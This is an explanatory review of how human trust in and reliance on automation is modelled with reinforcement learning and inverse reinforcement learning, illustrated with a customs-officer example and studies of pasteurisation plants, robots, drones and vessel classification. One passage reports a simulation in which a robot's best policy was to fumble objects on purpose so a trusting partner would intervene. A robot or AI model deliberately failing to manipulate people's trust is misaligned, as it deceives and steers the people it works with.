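# Modelling Human Trust and Reliance on Automation as Inverse Reinforcement Learning

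## Trust, reliance and learning from reward

Automation means machines, such as autopilots, robots and AI advisers, that perform or advise on tasks and decisions people could otherwise handle themselves. Researchers have tried for several decades to model why people do or don't use these machines. Some of their models come from reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that deals with learning from reward. In these models, a person's trust in the machine rises and falls with experience, and the person decides whether to use it with the aim of getting a high reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers record what the person does and infer the reward that would explain it.

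### Trust and reliance

Suppose a customs officer checks X-ray images of parcels using software that marks each image as suspect or clear. For each image, she either accepts the marking or goes by her own reading. The software is right 80% of the time, which is its reliability, and the officer is right 60% of the time when she works alone. Nobody has told her the software's reliability, so she uses her own estimate, the perceived reliability, which may be far from 80%. Her self-confidence is her trust in her own ability to do the job without the software. Reliance is the observable act of accepting the marking.

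Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Following the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived reliability is a belief, trust an attitude and reliance a behaviour. Each step only partly determines the next. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one experiment they describe, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did, having been modelled on their own behaviour.

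Trust ratings are a poor measure of reliance. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, find that trust and reliance usually rise together, but that the strength of the relationship varies widely. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they distrust.

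Over-reliance means following automation when one should not, as when the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours until they ran aground. Under-reliance means not following automation when one should, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Raees and Papangelis apply the terms to individual decisions, so that accepting wrong advice is over-reliance and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. By that standard, an officer who accepts every marking over-relies on the one parcel in five that is marked wrongly. Yet if she cannot tell the good markings from the bad, accepting them all is the best she can do. Judging a single decision is therefore different from judging the policy behind it, and models of reward mainly concern the policy.

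### From reward to choice, and back

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome or action. For the officer, it might assign 1 to a correct decision and 0 to a mistake. A Markov decision process uses a reward function to model decisions made over time. It consists of states (such as the parcel on the screen and the software's record so far), actions (accept the marking or decide alone), probabilities of moving from one state to the next, and rewards. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, specifies the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The best policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In symbols, it maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a discount factor between 0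 and 1.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns which actions to take from the rewards it receives. An officer who finds out at the end of each day which parcels held contraband could learn in this way when to follow the software.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as Ng and Russell (2000) put it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Jordan Alexander's 2018 introduction in The Gradient, *Learning from humans*, uses driving as an example. Nobody can list every rule of good driving and give each the right weight, but a program can search for weights that make recorded human driving score highest. The central difficulty, which Ng and Russell also identified, is that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every policy equally good. Bayesian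 IRL accommodates this by keeping a probability distribution over the possible rewards and updating it after each observed action.

People do not always take the best action, so most work on human choices replaces "optimal" with something softer. The usual assumption is noisy rationality, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality or the softmax rule: better actions are more likely, in proportion to the exponential of their expected reward times a coefficient κ. For the officer,

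P(follow) = exp(κ·R_follow) / [exp(κ·R_follow) + exp(κ·R_alone)]

where the two R's are the expected rewards of accepting the marking and of deciding alone. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024), in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, whose notation this is, call κ the rationality coefficient; other papers write β or η. With 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, R_follow is 0.8 and R_alone is 0.6. Dividing through leaves 1 / [1 + exp(−0.2κ)], so only the gap of 0.2 between the options matters.

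| κ | Chance of following | Expected share correct | Shortfall from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.700 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.746 | 0.054 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.796 | 0.004 |

At κ = 0 the officer might as well toss a coin, and as κ grows she approaches the perfect maximiser who always follows.

The table applies only if she knows both success rates, because the formula uses her perceived reliability and her self-confidence. If she wrongly believes that she is right 75% of the time, the gap shrinks to 0.05, and at κ = 20 she follows with probability 0.73. An officer with accurate beliefs about both rates and κ = 5 follows with the same probability, so an observer cannot distinguish the two officers from their choices in this one situation.

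Two principled arguments support the exponential form. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) consider a person who settles for an expected reward within some margin of the best. Of all the choice patterns that meet this condition, noisy rationality is the one with maximum entropy, meaning that it adds no further assumption. Each margin corresponds to one value of κ, and the last column of the table gives the margins for the officer. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes another derivation, by Ortega and Braun, in which an agent starts out indifferent between its actions and can put only limited effort into finding out which is best. Both arguments describe the kind of agent that would choose this way, but whether customs officers are such agents is an empirical question.

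The formula also fixes the odds between any two options regardless of what else is available, which can make its predictions about people look strange. If the officer gets a second program identical to the first, at κ = 5 her chance of deciding alone drops from 27% to 16%, even though the second program offers her nothing new. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes other models of noisy choice, including random-utility models, in which a person maximises a utility with random noise added. It also objects, more fundamentally, that people act for reasons that a single number per outcome does not capture.

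### Three separate claims

Describing trust and reliance as inverse reinforcement learning involves three claims: that trust follows a learning rule, that people choose to rely on automation to gain a reward, and that an observer can infer that reward from their behaviour. Each could be true while the others are false, so evidence for one does not support the others.

A learning rule for trust does not need a reward. The simplest, the delta rule, moves an estimate by a fixed fraction of the gap between what happened and what the person expected. In work that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues review, Lee and Moray predicted the trust ratings of people running a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant from their previous trust, the plant's performance and the occurrence of faults. Their trust equation does not include what the operators wanted. Gao and Lee later added a step from trust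 to use, in which the preference for automation equals trust minus self-confidence. This step has no payoff term either, so an operator's preference would be the same whether a mistake had serious consequences or none.

A person can choose actions for their reward without learning. An officer who reads "80% reliable" on a certificate, believes it and never revises that belief can still weigh 0.8 against 0.6 for every parcel.

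Even if someone always chooses to maximise reward, her choices may not reveal which reward she is maximising. An officer who accepts every marking may care about accuracy, or she may want to get through the pile quickly. Her reward is not identifiable from these choices, meaning that no amount of such data would determine it uniquely. An observer can also sometimes infer the reward of someone who does not maximise it. If an officer favoured whichever option she expected to be worse, an observer who knew this could infer her reward just as well as a maximiser's, by reversing the sign.

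The observer needs a known link between reward and behaviour, which Skalse and Abate (2024) call the behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They observe that most IRL algorithms use a fairly simple model, typically some form of noisy optimality, and that human data differ visibly from data generated on such assumptions. This may not matter to a programmer who wants a machine to imitate an expert, since the imitation can be good even if the inferred reward is not the expert's real one. But a psychologist who wants to know why the officer ignores the software needs the real reward, and most of the interest in applying IRL to trust is in explanations of this kind.

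### Whose reward?

In many papers on trust in robots, the reward function is for the robot and is not a theory of the person. Designers specify the reward, and an algorithm finds the robot behaviour that earns the most of it. The person is treated as part of the environment and represented by a probability model fitted to data. These papers usually use a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the decision maker has to infer a part of the state it cannot see. Here the decision maker is the robot, and the hidden part of the state is the person's trust.

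In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built such a model for a robot clearing three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the robot reached for an object, the participant could let it continue or step in and take the object. A success earned the team 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. A failure lost no points for a bottle, 4 for the can and 9 for the glass, and stepping in scored 0. Letting the robot try the glass therefore scores better on average than stepping in only if its chance of success exceeds 75%. For the can, the threshold is two thirds. The researchers chose the points, told the participants what they were, and paid a fixed sum for completing the study. Online participants received one dollar, and those who worked with a real robot received ten.

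Chen and colleagues assume the reward in their model of the human. In the model, participants follow the softmax rule over the same table of points, with no coefficient to estimate, which is equivalent to fixing κ at 1. They compared two versions on data from 222 people. In one, a participant's belief that the robot would succeed stayed constant; in the other, it rose with trust. The version with trust fitted slightly better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40. But it also has at least three more coefficients, and the two score about the same on Akaike's criterion, which subtracts one log unit for each coefficient. Both versions assume that people choose for reward, so the comparison doesn't test whether they do.

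The approach worked as engineering. The trust-aware robot began with the bottles and left the glass until trust had grown, while a comparison robot that ignored trust went for the glass first. Teams with the trust-aware robot scored significantly more, both among 201 people online and among 20 working with a real robot arm. A simulation shows that the reward being maximised was the robot's. Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of dropping the glass, lowered the reward for clearing a bottle to 0.3 and allowed deliberate failures. The best policy was then to fumble the bottles on purpose in front of a trusting partner, which made the partner more likely to step in and save the glass. This policy averaged −1.36 points, against −1.65 for one that maximised trust.

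*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) does not include reward in its model of the human. Participants searched simulated buildings for gunmen, with 15 buildings per mission, and chose light or heavy armour for each building with a robot's advice. Light armour took 3 seconds and heavy armour 7, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. The robot was right 70% of the time, though participants did not know this figure. From the choices and response times of 196 people, the researchers estimated two hidden states, trust and workload, each either high or low. People in the high-trust state agreed with the robot 97.87% of the time, and people in the low-trust state disagreed 99.71% of the time. Because these figures are so close to 100%, "trust" in this model is hardly more than a name for the disposition to agree, and almost nothing remains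 of Lee and See's distinction between attitude and act.

The machine chose how much information to show alongside its advice. Its reward penalised time lost through armour choices and through slow responses, and the designers set the relative weight of the two. In tests with 197 further participants, results for the adaptive displays fell between those for constant high and constant low information on both measures. Raising the weight on correct decisions moved the results closer to those for constant high information.

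The same reward can be used to judge the participants' choices. Gunmen were in half the buildings, so they were present 30% of the time when the robot advised light armour. Following that advice took 3 + 0.3 × 20 = 9 seconds on average, compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who knew the robot's reliability, had no other information and wanted only to save time would have worn heavy armour in every building. But in the fitted model, a trusting person has the same 97.87% chance of agreeing with either recommendation, although the recommendation does affect whether the person is in the trusting state. The model describes what people did, and it would have been just as useful to the controller if they had chosen badly.

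Recent work continues both lines. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) models a person's choice between robot and manual delivery as depending on a hidden trust state, high or low, and on the delivery's complexity. It does not give the person a reward function. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier planners for assuming that the human maximises a fixed reward. They design a controller for a car that must repeatedly merge in front of the same driver, and model the driver as noisily rational, with weights on progress and safety that shift with her beliefs about the car. The car infers these weights during the interaction and minimises a cost function that the designers specified.

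Bhat and colleagues explicitly distinguish a person's "personal" reward from the robot's "designer-set" reward, since the two may differ. They use Bayesian IRL to estimate the personal reward from the advice the person accepts or rejects. They write that much of the earlier work on trust-aware planning assumes a single reward function that the human and robot both know and share.

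## How trust changes with each success and failure

The claim that trust follows a learning rule is the easiest of the three to test on its own. An experimenter can ask people after every trial how much they trust a machine, record whether the machine was right, and look for a rule that predicts the ratings from the machine's record. The proposed rules differ mainly in how long a success or failure continues to affect trust.

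### Lee and Moray's time-series model

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, participants ran the simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. As Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) describe it in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, participants controlled two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. A pump responded inaccurately on trials 26 and 40. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. Their ratings rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply at the two faults.

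Raeth and Reising (1998), who adapted the model for fighter pilots in _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_, give the fitted equation. With the products multiplied out, it is

T(t) = 0.570·T(t−1) − 0.740·F(t) + 0.296·F(t−1) + 0.062·P(t) − 0.013·P(t−1)

T is trust, P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible, and F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 (a 15% error) to 4 (a 35% error). The current trial is t, and the previous one is t−1.

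If a fault of size 4 lasts for one trial and performance stays the same, trust drops by 0.740 × 4 = 2.96 points. On the next trial, 57% of that loss carries over, but the term for the previous fault adds back 1.18 points, so trust is 0.50 points lower than it would have been without the fault. One trial later, the difference is 0.29. If the fault persists, the loss grows from 2.96 towards 4.13. Lee (1992) also reports in the thesis *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* that the effects of temporary and continuing faults were spread over several trials.

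The equation goes back only one trial because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, adding values from two or three trials back did not improve the fit. Earlier events still affect later ratings, since each rating depends on the one before, but their effect fades.

Lee and Moray fitted a curve without assuming anything about how a sensible person would learn. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model does not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities, and that it applies only where someone has measured performance and faults in the same way.

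### Keeping count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, start by assuming that a person counts the automation's successes and failures. If the customs officer finds out after each parcel whether the software was right, her trust is α/(α + β), where α grows with each success and β with each failure. When both begin at 1 and each outcome adds 1, nine correct markings raise her trust to 10/11, or 0.909. One error then lowers it to 10/12, or 0.833.

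These two numbers define a Beta distribution over all possible reliabilities between 0 and 1, with mean α/(α + β). Starting both at 1 makes all reliabilities equally likely before any evidence (a uniform prior). If the software's reliability never changes and its errors occur at random, the officer is an ideal learner, because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, leads to exactly this count.

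Guo and Yang let successes and failures add different amounts, wˢ and wᶠ. Over many trials with reliability r, trust then settles at

r·wˢ / [r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ]

With equal weights, this is r. But if failures count double and an officer's software is right 80% of the time, her trust settles at 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4) = 0.667. If trust is an attitude, as Lee and See define it, it may well be lower than the software's reliability without being a mistake. As an estimate of reliability, though, 0.667 is too low, and more experience won't correct it. The "Bayesian inference" in the paper's subtitle refers to how the researchers estimate a participant's starting values and weights from that person's ratings and those of earlier participants. The participant updates by Bayes' rule only if the two weights are equal.

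### Discounting old evidence

The delta rule counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and each outcome moves the trust estimate toward that value by a fixed fraction of the gap, called the learning rate. One failure lowers an estimate of 0.909 to 0.909 × (1 − 0.35) = 0.591 at a learning rate of 0.35, and to 0.882 at a rate of 0.03. The table follows the officer's trust from there.

| Rule | After the error | After one more success | Successes needed to regain 0.909 |
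|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, both weights 1 | 0.833 | 0.846 | 10 |
| Beta, failure weight 2 | 0.769 | 0.786 | 20 |
| Delta, rate 0.35 | 0.591 | 0.734 | 4 |
| Delta, rate 0.03 | 0.882 | 0.885 | 9 |

With both weights at 1, the Beta rule works like the fixed-learning-rate rule in that it moves the estimate by a fraction of the gap between it and the latest outcome, but the fraction shrinks as evidence builds up. It is 1/3 for the first parcel, 1/12 for the tenth and 1/102 for the hundredth. An officer who updates this way changes her estimate less and less, which is right if the software never changes. With a fixed learning rate, her estimate never settles because recent outcomes always count more than older ones. At a rate of 0.35, the latest parcel contributes 35% of her estimate, the one before it 23% and the one before that 15%.

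The order of events therefore affects trust for the officer who follows the delta rule, but not for the one who follows the Beta rule. The Beta rule uses only the total numbers of successes and failures, so order makes no difference, whatever its two weights are. For example, nine successes and one failure leave trust at 0.833 whether the failure comes first or last. Under a delta rule that starts at 0.5 with a rate of 0.35, trust ends at 0.986 if the failure comes first and 0.643 if it comes last.

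A delta rule has to compromise between reacting quickly and remembering for a long time. The two-speed version, which psychologists call the two-kernel delta rule, keeps a slow estimate and a fast one, both with the same starting point. The person reports the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, a sign that something has changed, in which case she reports the fast one. Take rates of 0.03 and 0.35, a threshold of 0.30, and both estimates at 0.909. After one failure, the estimates are 0.882 and 0.591. They differ by 0.29, so the officer reports 0.882. A second failure takes them to 0.855 and 0.384, and she reports 0.384. One success brings them back within 0.30 of each other, and she reports 0.860. Her trust appears to collapse and recover within two parcels, although both estimates updated as usual. The rule would suit a world that is mostly stable but occasionally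 changes abruptly.

### Being right and being rewarded

In reinforcement learning, an agent updates its estimate of an action's value with the same arithmetic, using the gap between the reward it received and the reward it expected. *Learning to Trust* (2026) models how people learn the reliability of an AI's stated confidence, using a delta rule that the paper calls equivalent to a standard reinforcement-learning update. In place of a reward, the rule uses an outcome of 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong.

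The officer's estimate of how often the software is right can differ from the value she learns to place on using it. Suppose that missing contraband is ten times as bad for her as opening an innocent parcel. Her estimate of the software's reliability falls by the same amount whether it clears a parcel of drugs or flags a parcel of socks, but if she follows the advice, her reward is ten times worse after the first error. The estimate and the value coincide only if she always follows the advice and her reward is 1 for every correct decision and 0 for every mistake. She can also learn how reliable the software is by watching it, even if she never follows its advice, whereas she must use it at least sometimes to learn its value from reward.

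Trust ratings depend on more than whether the advice was correct. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, 75 people looked at 150 pictures and then, in 40 trials, picked which of two pictures they had seen before. In each trial they chose, received advice from an aid that was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, chose again, learned whether their final answer was correct, and rated their trust from 0 to 100. Wrong advice lowered trust by an average of 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a right answer, and by 3.7 when they kept the right answer. Correct advice raised trust by an average of 1.9 points when it led them to correct a mistake, and by 1.2 when it confirmed their first choice.

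Yang and colleagues classify the first of these differences as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. It could also be a sign that reward affects how people update their trust, since participants earned a bonus for good performance. But reward cannot fully explain the updates, because trust still fell by 4.2 points when people's initial answer was wrong and the aid agreed with it, even though the advice did not change the result.

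Some engineers include a reward in the trust update. Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, had a person demonstrate a task by moving a robot's arm, inferred a reward function from the demonstrations, and used it to decide what counted as success at each moment of the robot's own attempt. However, the models that researchers have tested most carefully against human ratings update trust using only whether the automation was correct.

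### Eight models and 240 people

The most thorough of these tests is in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024), which reanalysed three experiments by Hutchinson and others with 260 students at the University of Western Australia. The reanalysis covered 240 of the students and excluded 20 who seemed not to be taking the ratings seriously, for instance because they left the slider at its default more than half the time.

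Participants used a set of rules to classify vessels on a sea chart into six types, such as cargo vessel. For each vessel, they made their own classification, stated how confident they were, saw the automation's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the right answer and used a slider, which reset to 50% each time, to estimate the probability that the automation's next classification would be correct. This rating measures perceived reliability, which is narrower than trust. There were eight conditions.

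| Experiment | Vessels | Reliability of the automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 vessels, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | Alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, starting high or starting low; or 75% throughout |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 vessels, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

The participants got no warning of the changes. They heard about the automation's reliability in advance only in the third experiment, when they were told it had been right 90% of the time in the past.

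Strickland and colleagues fitted eight models to each person's series of judgements:

- the Beta rule with equal weights, which they call the static Bayesian model
- the delta rule
- the two-speed delta rule
- recall of a single past outcome, with recent ones more likely to come to mind
- recall of either the latest outcome or the average of all of them
- recall of what happened after earlier runs of outcomes that matched the latest run
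- a step model, nicknamed "if it ain't broke", in which people keep counting until the evidence suggests that reliability has changed, and then start a new count
- no updating at all, as a baseline

They compared the models on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and charges for each adjustable number.

The two-speed rule ranked first in seven of the eight conditions. In the eighth, which started at 55%, recall of a single outcome ranked first, but only because of one participant who answered in an idiosyncratic way. Without this person, the two-speed rule ranked first there too. The average slow rate was between 0.01 and 0.04 depending on the condition, and the average fast rate between 0.11 and 0.44. The ordinary delta rule usually did fairly well. However, people reacted strongly to the latest outcome while keeping a long memory of how the automation had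 been doing, and a rate high enough to match the strong reactions was too high to match the long memory.

The long memory also shows in the raw data. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (2022) reports the second and third of these experiments. In it, Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues found that a period of low reliability lowered people's estimates even after reliability had recovered. A slow rate of 0.03 would produce this, since about 30% of the estimate still comes from before the change 40 vessels later.

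The static Bayesian model did badly, even when its central assumption of constant reliability was true. With reliability at 75% throughout, it scored slightly worse than the model with no updating, because BIC penalizes extra parameters and its extra parameter improved the fit very little. An ideal learner in that condition would soon have stopped moving the slider much, but participants kept reacting to every success and failure. Guo and Yang's version with separate weights was not among the eight models, but it would have the same problem because it also ignores the order of events.

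People differed widely within each condition, which the totals don't show. Most participants (83%) had one model that clearly fitted them best. Among these, the two-speed rule fitted best for 17 to 48%, depending on the condition, and the static Bayesian model for at most 9%. The no-updating model fitted best for 47% when reliability dipped only to 70%, and for 4% when it fell to 30%. (The article's text gives the lower figure as 7%, but its table gives 4%.) Strickland and colleagues suggest that some of the people who fitted the no-updating model were not trying to learn.

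How people give their answers may affect which model performs best. Earlier work by Gallistel and others favoured the step model, but in those experiments the slider stayed where the participant had last left it, so leaving it alone was easier than making a small adjustment. Resetting the slider to 50% removes that temptation but may pull answers towards the middle. When Strickland and colleagues allowed for systematic distortion in how people report probabilities, the two-speed rule still performed best.

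Ratings of trust, as opposed to judgements of reliability, sometimes do not follow the machine's reliability at all. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, trust ratings did not differ between people whose automation was improving and people whose automation was getting worse, and did not change from block to block. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports that trust fell whether reliability was rising or falling. In the picture experiment, by contrast, average trust after 40 trials was 57, 74 and 82 for aids that were 70, 80 and 90% reliable.

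### What a small prediction error shows

Guo and Yang's results seem at first to contradict Strickland's. They used trust ratings from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats, across 100 trials. The drones' threat detector was 70, 80 or 90% reliable. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the Beta model's predictions had a root-mean-square error of 0.072, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. To make the comparison fair, Guo and Yang had to remove Optimo's information about the person's behaviour.

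However, Guo and Yang gave the model each participant's first ten ratings and then another every ten trials, and the model used each new rating to correct its predictions. The error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Since most people's trust changed little after the early trials, a recent rating is a good guide to the next. Guo and Yang did not test how accurate the predictions would be if they just repeated the last known rating, which would have shown how much the learning rule contributed.

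*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) separates two kinds of model. One predicts all ten later beliefs from a person's opening belief and the sequence of right and wrong answers. The other uses the person's actual previous report on every trial and predicts only the next change in belief. The main comparison covers 18 models of the first kind, including Bayesian learning, recency and plain inertia. The paper uses the second kind only as a check. Guo and Yang's test falls between the two.

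They also sorted their participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust responds to performance and then stabilises; "oscillators", whose trust keeps swinging; and "disbelievers", whose trust stays close to zero. The sorting used two measures, a person's average (log) trust and the size of the model's prediction error for that person. A Bayesian decision maker here is therefore roughly someone whom the model predicts well and who does not distrust the drones throughout. The sorting did not test Bayesian learning against alternatives, and some of the oscillators might be fairly regular learners with a fast learning rate.

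The success of Guo and Yang's model isn't evidence for ideal learning either. In the fitted model, failures generally weighed more than successes, and a person with such weights settles below the true reliability. If trust is an estimate of reliability, the model predicts well partly because it allows people's estimates to be wrong. If trust is something else, the accuracy of the ratings doesn't show whether people estimate reliability rationally. The two studies are compatible because trust in a machine of constant reliability mostly levels off, and many rules can fit a flat line. Distinguishing between those rules requires a machine whose reliability changes and a model comparison that is sensitive to the order of successes and failures.

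*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash and colleagues, 2021) also finds distinct groups. The researchers showed people recordings of a simulated self-driving car passing through ten intersections, at some of which it braked late and hard. They used ratings from 138 people to separate a "confident" group from a "skeptical" one. The confident group started with higher trust, lost it more slowly after the hard braking, and had more trust during the recovery. Across participants, trust recovered more slowly after a bad stop than it had grown at the beginning. This is hard to explain with a delta rule that has a single fixed rate, because that rule makes upward steps larger when trust is low.

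### Why failures move trust more

Researchers usually describe trust as hard to gain and easy to lose. Guo and Yang built this into their model as one of three established properties of trust, and *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* also presents it as established. The usual evidence is that trust ratings fall further after a failure than they rise after a success. In the picture experiment, ratings fell by an average of 3.7 to 5.0 points after a failure and rose by 1.2 to 1.9 after a success.

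A learner that gives successes and failures equal weight would show the same pattern. At 0.909, the next failure lowers the officer's trust by 0.076, while the next success raises it by 0.008. The failure has ten times the effect because she was expecting a success. The delta rule gives the same ratio at any learning rate. The pattern can even be explained without psychology, because the rises and falls must cancel out once trust has levelled off. A machine that is right 80% of the time produces four rises for every fall, so each fall must be four times as large as each rise. For aids that are 70 to 90% reliable, the ratio would be between 2.3 and 9, and in the picture experiment it was about 3.

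Yet the same experiment offers weak evidence against this explanation. If surprise were all that mattered, failures should lower trust more when the aid is 90% reliable, because people expect more of it. Yang and colleagues found no significant effect of reliability on how much people adjusted their trust, although with 75 people divided among three reliability levels, they could easily have missed one.

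Final trust in the picture experiment is better evidence for a real asymmetry. It was below the aid's reliability at every level, ending at 57 when the aid was 70% reliable, 74 at 80% and 82 at 90%. If trust ratings are read as probabilities and had settled by then, Guo and Yang's formula implies that a failure weighed between 1.4 and 2 times as much as a success. That agrees with the weights they found for the drones, but both estimates treat ratings as probabilities, and someone who sets the slider to 74 may not mean that the aid is right 74% of the time.

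Yaniv and Kleinberger avoided the problem by studying advice taking. They first gave one group accurate advice and another inaccurate advice, then gave both groups advice of the same middling quality. The first group reduced the weight it put on the advice by more than the second group increased it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* offers a possible explanation. Someone who trusts an adviser expects every recommendation to be close to the truth, so a single bad one contradicts that belief. Someone who distrusts an adviser expects the recommendations to be widely scattered, with some close to the truth, so a good one doesn't contradict that belief. If this is right, people learn more from failures because failures are more informative given their prior beliefs, and the asymmetry need not be a bias.

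### Is it rational to favour recent evidence?

Strickland and colleagues point out that giving extra weight to recent outcomes makes sense when reliability changes. If an enemy tampers with a decision aid that has worked well for months, an operator who weighs all experience equally will keep trusting it for too long.

A higher learning rate gives recent outcomes more weight, which makes the estimate of reliability adapt faster but also makes it noisier. Suppose the true reliability is 75% and errors fall at random. The estimate will have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points with a learning rate of 0.35, and about 5 with a rate of 0.03. When reliability changes, the fast estimate covers half the distance to the new level in two trials, while the slow one takes 23. In the vessel experiments, reliability changed at most once every 40 vessels, so a learner could use a much longer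 memory than the fast rate allows. Using the fast estimate only when it differs greatly from the slow one is a reasonable compromise, but a couple of chance errors in a row can trigger the switch.

In these experiments, the latest outcome was a misleading guide to the next one because each block of vessels had a fixed number of correct recommendations. When nine out of ten were correct, the one error guaranteed that the rest of the block would be correct, so a participant who knew this should have raised her estimate after the error. Participants couldn't have known this at the start, and errors do cluster in most real settings, so they may have followed a habit that makes sense elsewhere but didn't suit these experiments.

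If people adapted their learning to the situation, they would use higher learning rates where reliability was less stable. Strickland and colleagues found that learning rates differed little between conditions, including the one in which reliability never changed. But 160 vessels gave participants little experience for judging how often the automation's reliability changes. We therefore can't tell from the rates whether people overreact to single outcomes or react reasonably to automation whose reliability they believe is changeable. To find out, researchers would have to ask people how often they expect reliability to change, or measure that expectation another way.

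Whether people seem to react too much or too little also depends on how many outcomes they have already seen. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) compared 3,430 changes in people's beliefs about an AI's accuracy with the changes that Bayes' rule required, and found that people moved in the right direction but only about half as far (a slope of 0.52). A single fixed learning rate could produce both this underreaction and the overreaction in the vessel data. At a rate of 0.15, someone with no strong initial opinion moves less than half as far as the ideal learner after the first outcome, and about fifteen times as far after the hundredth.

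None of these rules covers how people act on their estimate of the automation's reliability. Hutchinson and colleagues found that participants accepted more advice the further this estimate exceeded their confidence in their own classifications. But a period of low reliability weakened the relationship between acceptance and perceived reliability.

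## Learning when to use the automation

Knowing how reliable a machine is does not settle whether to use it, since the person may be better at the job. In 1994 Lee and Moray studied this choice in their simulated pasteurisation plant and found that operators' use of automatic control was strongly correlated with trust minus self-confidence. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give the equation:

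A(t) = φ·A(t−1) + a₁·[T(t) − SC(t)] + a₂·B + noise

A(t) is the percentage of automatic control on trial t, T is trust, SC is self-confidence, and B is the operator's individual bias towards manual operation. The first term represents habit or inertia, since operators who used the automation on the last trial tend to use it again, whatever they now think of it.

The equation summarises behaviour but does not explain it. Other researchers have tried to explain it with forward models. In this approach, researchers specify how a person learns and what she wants, simulate the resulting behaviour, and compare it with what people do. Such a model can supply the link between reward and behaviour that inverse reinforcement learning needs.

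### A preference that must cross a threshold

Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, start from decision field theory, a psychological theory of deliberation. The theory holds that a person's attention shifts between possible events as she deliberates. Each moment of thought adds to a running preference for one option or the other, depending on the payoffs she has in mind, and she decides when the preference crosses a threshold. The original theory covers a single decision. Operators make a series of decisions, each of which affects what they see next, so Gao and Lee added a feedback loop in which experience changes the operator's beliefs.

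The operator holds one belief about the capability of the automation and another about her own capability at manual control, both on a scale from 0 to 1. When she can see how well a mode is working, her belief about it follows a delta rule:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁)·[C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

C is the true capability, and b₁ is larger when the display is harder to read. When she cannot see how the mode is working, her belief drifts back towards its starting value. Trust then follows her belief about the automation with a lag: T(n) = (1−s)·T(n−1) + s·B(n) + noise. Self-confidence (SC) follows her belief about manual control in the same way. Her preference for automation is P = T − SC. She switches to automatic control when P rises above θ and to manual control when it falls below −θ. Otherwise, she stays in her current mode.

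Gao and Lee set θ at 0.27. If the customs officer's trust has settled at 0.8 and her self-confidence at 0.6, her preference is 0.2, not enough to make her switch. Without the noise, she would keep using the software if she started the day with it and keep working alone if she started without it, although in both cases she trusts the software more than herself. With noise, she would probably end up using the software, since her preference is much closer to the upper threshold than the lower one.

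The preference contains no payoffs, but the stakes can still matter through θ, which Gao and Lee expect to be higher when a decision is important or risky.

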